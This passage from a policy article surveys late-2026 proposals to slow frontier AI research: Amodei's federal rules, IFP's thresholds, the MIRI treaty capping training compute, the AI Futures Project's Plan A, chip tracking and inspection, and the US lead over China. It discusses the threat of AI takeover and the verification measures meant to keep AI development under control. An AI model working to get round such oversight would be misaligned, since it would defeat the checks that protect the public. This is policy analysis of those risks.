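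None of these measures slows research by itself, but a speed limit would be hard to enforce without them. Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland supports all of this. He sees huge problems with letting officials judge that risk, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

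According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomes voluntary promises but thinks they are too fragile, because one company that backs out can endanger the public. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that followed the rules would remain liable for harm they caused, which would give them a reason to do more than the minimum.

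A law would also avoid the antitrust problem that a private agreement creates. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a pact among the leading developers to delay their next models could look like such an agreement. Companies that slow down because a statute requires it are not making a deal with their rivals. If Congress preferred to leave the details to the industry, it could exempt agreements that a regulator had approved. The regulator would have to keep monitoring the companies, because those that meet to limit training could also agree to raise prices.

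### Slowing only after a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that experts specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power out of that research and into serving customers, building applications, or research that makes further automation safer.

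This makes slowing down cheaper for the company, because its chips keep earning money. Like a waiting period, it may also appeal to people who don't expect a takeoff, since little would be lost if none came. IFP wants any early measure to be worthwhile even if the danger proves small, and to avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

IFP's plan leaves open two of its most important details, the thresholds and how long policymakers would have to act if progress is exponential. METR took about ten weeks to establish how far AI was speeding up research at one company. If officials needed that long to confirm that a company had crossed a threshold, a fast takeoff could be well past it by then. As with minimum shares for customers, the company could later move the chips back into research. IFP also says that AI could still improve much faster than today under its version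 of pacing, so people who want a takeoff to last many years would need something stricter.

### Who would hold the power

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, the former Trump official, suggested in September that the companies' appeals were an attempt to capture the regulators. Hot Air, a conservative site, makes the charge in more detail, arguing that Amodei's rules would rely on outside evaluators with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic, which would give the company influence over its competitors.

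A company can profit from a rule that is also good for the public, so Anthropic's motives don't settle the matter. Who does the testing matters more. The American government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The government would therefore have to rely on private evaluators, few of whom understand frontier models. IFP proposes giving the centre at least $84 million a year, which anyone worried about regulatory capture has good reason to support.

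Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave well but doesn't ask how to do the same for the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam adds that established companies would end up writing the rules and shutting others out because they can afford many lawyers. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secretive decisions. But any official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop a harmless one, and in a close race that delay would hurt its developer.

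American officials don't currently have this power, and Congress would have to create it. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a law that Trump opposed would need votes from at least 11 Republican senators and around 30 House Republicans.

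Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, one of the two bills closest to the subject, and Lau and colleagues say the new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. The other bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is meant to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The first would help people see a takeoff coming and the second would ban its end point, but neither sets a limit on its speed.

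### A treaty against superintelligence

American law can't stop a developer in another country. The most detailed plan for restraining developers across borders is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI takeover. The agreement is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers learn how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead it, and either could veto decisions by its technical staff.

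The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.

The upper limit is low, at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. People could keep using existing models, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

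To enforce these limits, countries would gather their AI chips in declared sites within 120 days. Anyone could keep up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would update their lists of larger clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving one.

The agreement also bans research into better training methods, which is its most drastic part. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better algorithms would soon make the limits too high. They hope to keep the ban narrow and to exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars.

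Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues admit their plan would give up America's lead, might expose secrets to inspectors and could help authoritarian governments. They also say governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

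### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, another deal between the same two countries. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in July, they stressed that it was a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarises a report's timetable for a US-China agreement. In 2029 the two countries agree to pause the development of new models while people go on using existing ones. Most other countries join within about a year. From 2030 to 2035 AI is allowed to improve, but only up to the level of the best human experts. That ceiling stays in place until 2039 while researchers learn to train honest AI and to check that they have succeeded. By 2035 AI does about 85% of work, the economy is doubling every year, and Americans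 receive around $1 million each in annual dividends. The economic forecast is the least believable part, but it shows that the report doesn't treat a slowdown as a sacrifice.

Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban work on better algorithms, whereas the AI Futures Project's Plan A would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Publishing everything weakens the motive to race, because a company can't keep its discoveries to itself. But a cheat could also use the published research to get more out of a hidden stock of chips. To prevent that, Plan A relies partly on deterrence, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase adapts the cold war's "mutually assured destruction" and presumably means that each side could destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated.

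The politics may be harder than the engineering. In the Plan A scenario, the American government makes only good choices, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer contributed to the scenario. Everyone else behaves naturally, and tries to thwart America when that serves their interests. Semafor's *View* compares this to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. In late 2026, the plan's assumption about Washington looked at least as doubtful as any of its assumptions about Beijing.

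### What chip tracking would catch and miss

Both plans depend on knowing where the chips are. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from only a few factories. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity, and intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are. Inspectors could compare factory and shipping records with what they find at each site, and whistleblowers could report what is missing.

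After finding a chip, inspectors would still need to tell whether it was training a model or running a finished one. Scher and colleagues don't think devices built into chips can do this securely yet, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. IFP wants the government and industry to develop better tools together and to build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to learn to monitor computing power without the other side's help.

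Chips already in circulation are a harder problem than new ones. A hidden cluster will be just as dangerous after new production outnumbers the old stock, as it soon will. America's experience with export controls isn't encouraging. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips, and Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department spent months investigating it before handing the case to the Justice Department. Commerce blacklisted the company only in November 2026. That same month, it moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. China opposes these controls, but it would have consented to a treaty and would have inspectors on its soil, so the record is a better guide to how countries outside a treaty would behave than to how its members would.

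Small clusters become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would need about two years to reach the treaty's upper limit of 10^24. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, after three years the same 16 chips could match a model trained at today's limit in under a month. Inspectors would not be looking for them, because the treaty allows anyone to own a cluster that small.

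Scher and colleagues propose a research ban, but ideas are much harder to track than chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. A single discovery, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed for training about sevenfold, roughly two years' worth of normal progress. Another such discovery could come from a small team or from an AI system assisting with research. The ban would therefore be far more reliable if countries adopted it before AI could do most of the research.

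### How far the arms-control comparison goes

Treaty supporters point out that hostile countries have accepted this kind of limit before. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the older Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the great powers to scrap dozens of warships. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Their START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads and led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years.

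These treaties show that rivals sometimes restrain themselves. Countries that distrusted each other accepted numerical limits, admitted inspectors and destroyed valuable weapons. But as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the precedents show that such terms are politically possible, not that they would work for AI.

The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway. Most people would still call the treaty a success. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy humanity, a treaty against superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure.

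Nuclear limits also stay meaningful over time, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall by two-thirds every year, as the computing power needed for a given AI capability does. A missile silo has no other use, while a data centre has many. In this respect AI is closer to chemistry, where inspectors have to keep weapons out of an industry that everyone needs. That comparison is also somewhat encouraging, since inspectors have dealt with 97 declared chemical weapons factories.

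The naval treaty limited battleships, and the powers went on to compete in building cruisers instead. A limit on large training runs could push developers towards better algorithms in the same way, which is the strongest argument for restricting research as well. A treaty might also come too late. The START negotiations took nine years, on and off, and an unrestrained takeoff might be long over in that time.

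### Where governments stood in December 2026

In September, Trump gathered technology executives to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, in The Brussels Times, describes the accord as mainly self-regulation. Because it is voluntary, it doesn't increase the expected penalty for racing. It may still help a little with detection, since Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies.

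Trump has refused to slow AI development. He told the United Nations that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He has been more willing to talk to China. In September the two countries set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and they now have a regular dialogue on AI. When Trump met Xi Jinping in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, his Treasury secretary said. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentions the agreement. Such a promise would not slow research, but it shows that the two leaders can discuss limits.

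Other leaders have called for more control without agreeing on how to exercise it. Several did so at the United Nations in September. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, welcomed their calls for pacing but said practical solutions were urgently needed (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). By November, 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. At a summit in Barbados that month, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to draw up a common framework for AI risks within a year. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit was never meant to produce a treaty or binding rules.

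Britain went furthest in describing the danger. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI which builds itself without human control would be a dangerous tipping point. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

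- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The compact would make a later limit on speed easier to enforce, but none of the four guardrails sets one. Britain also plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham hopes leaders will sign in November 2027. That will be too late to prepare for full recursive self-improvement if the extrapolation that puts it less than a year away is roughly right.

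As of early December 2026, no government appears to have a binding rule that limits how fast its own companies may do AI research. The closest thing is America's export controls, which restrict the chips that Chinese developers can buy, but these are meant to slow research in China, not in the United States. Even that policy has wavered. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

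### Does a slowdown fit inside the American lead?

Without a treaty, the United States could slow down only while it stayed ahead of China. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

This allowance is the same whether America slows down or stops. Suppose America is a year ahead and halves its pace while China continues at full speed. China catches up after two years, during which America makes one year's progress, so the slowdown adds one year. If America stops completely, China catches up after one year, so stopping also adds one year. The added time grows only if China slows down too. The table shows how much time America gains before China catches up if America halves its pace.

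| China's pace | With a six-month lead | With a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months | 1 year |
| Three-quarters | 1 year | 2 years |
| Three-fifths | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Half, the same as America | No limit | No limit |

The calculation assumes steady progress, so it would not hold if either side entered a takeoff. But it explains why Amodei emphasises export controls so heavily. He hopes for an extra year or two, and the present lead provides one year at best. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and stop Chinese developers from using data centres abroad. He would also protect American models from theft and from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another's outputs. If these measures cut China's pace by a quarter, a 12-month lead would provide two years. China might slow somewhat anyway, since its developers partly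 follow American ones.

No plausible set of export controls would provide the many years that Lifland thinks safety needs. For a delay that long, China would have to slow down almost as much as America, which it probably wouldn't do without a deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He thinks America should resume only if China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

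Lifland reads Amodei as implying that America can make the risk very small without China's cooperation. That is a fair reading of the November essay, which says little about international coordination, but Amodei's September plan included talks with China on safety. Their underlying disagreement, as with compute caps, is about how much time safety needs. If a year or two is enough, export controls might lengthen America's lead enough for it to slow down that long without China catching up. If safety takes a decade, export controls could at most provide time to reach an agreement.

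The two strategies also conflict. China has less reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to lengthen its lead, and may suspect that the limits are meant to lengthen it further. IFP regards the lead as leverage in negotiations, but it can produce a deal only if America is willing to give some of it up. If America pauses first, however, it uses up its lead before China has promised anything.

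Amodei would need reliable information about Chinese data centres to know how much of the lead was left, and Lifland would need it to know whether China was keeping its word. IFP recommends using the existing dialogue to work out risk guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. Neither country would have to slow down to begin that work, so a government still undecided about pacing could start now.
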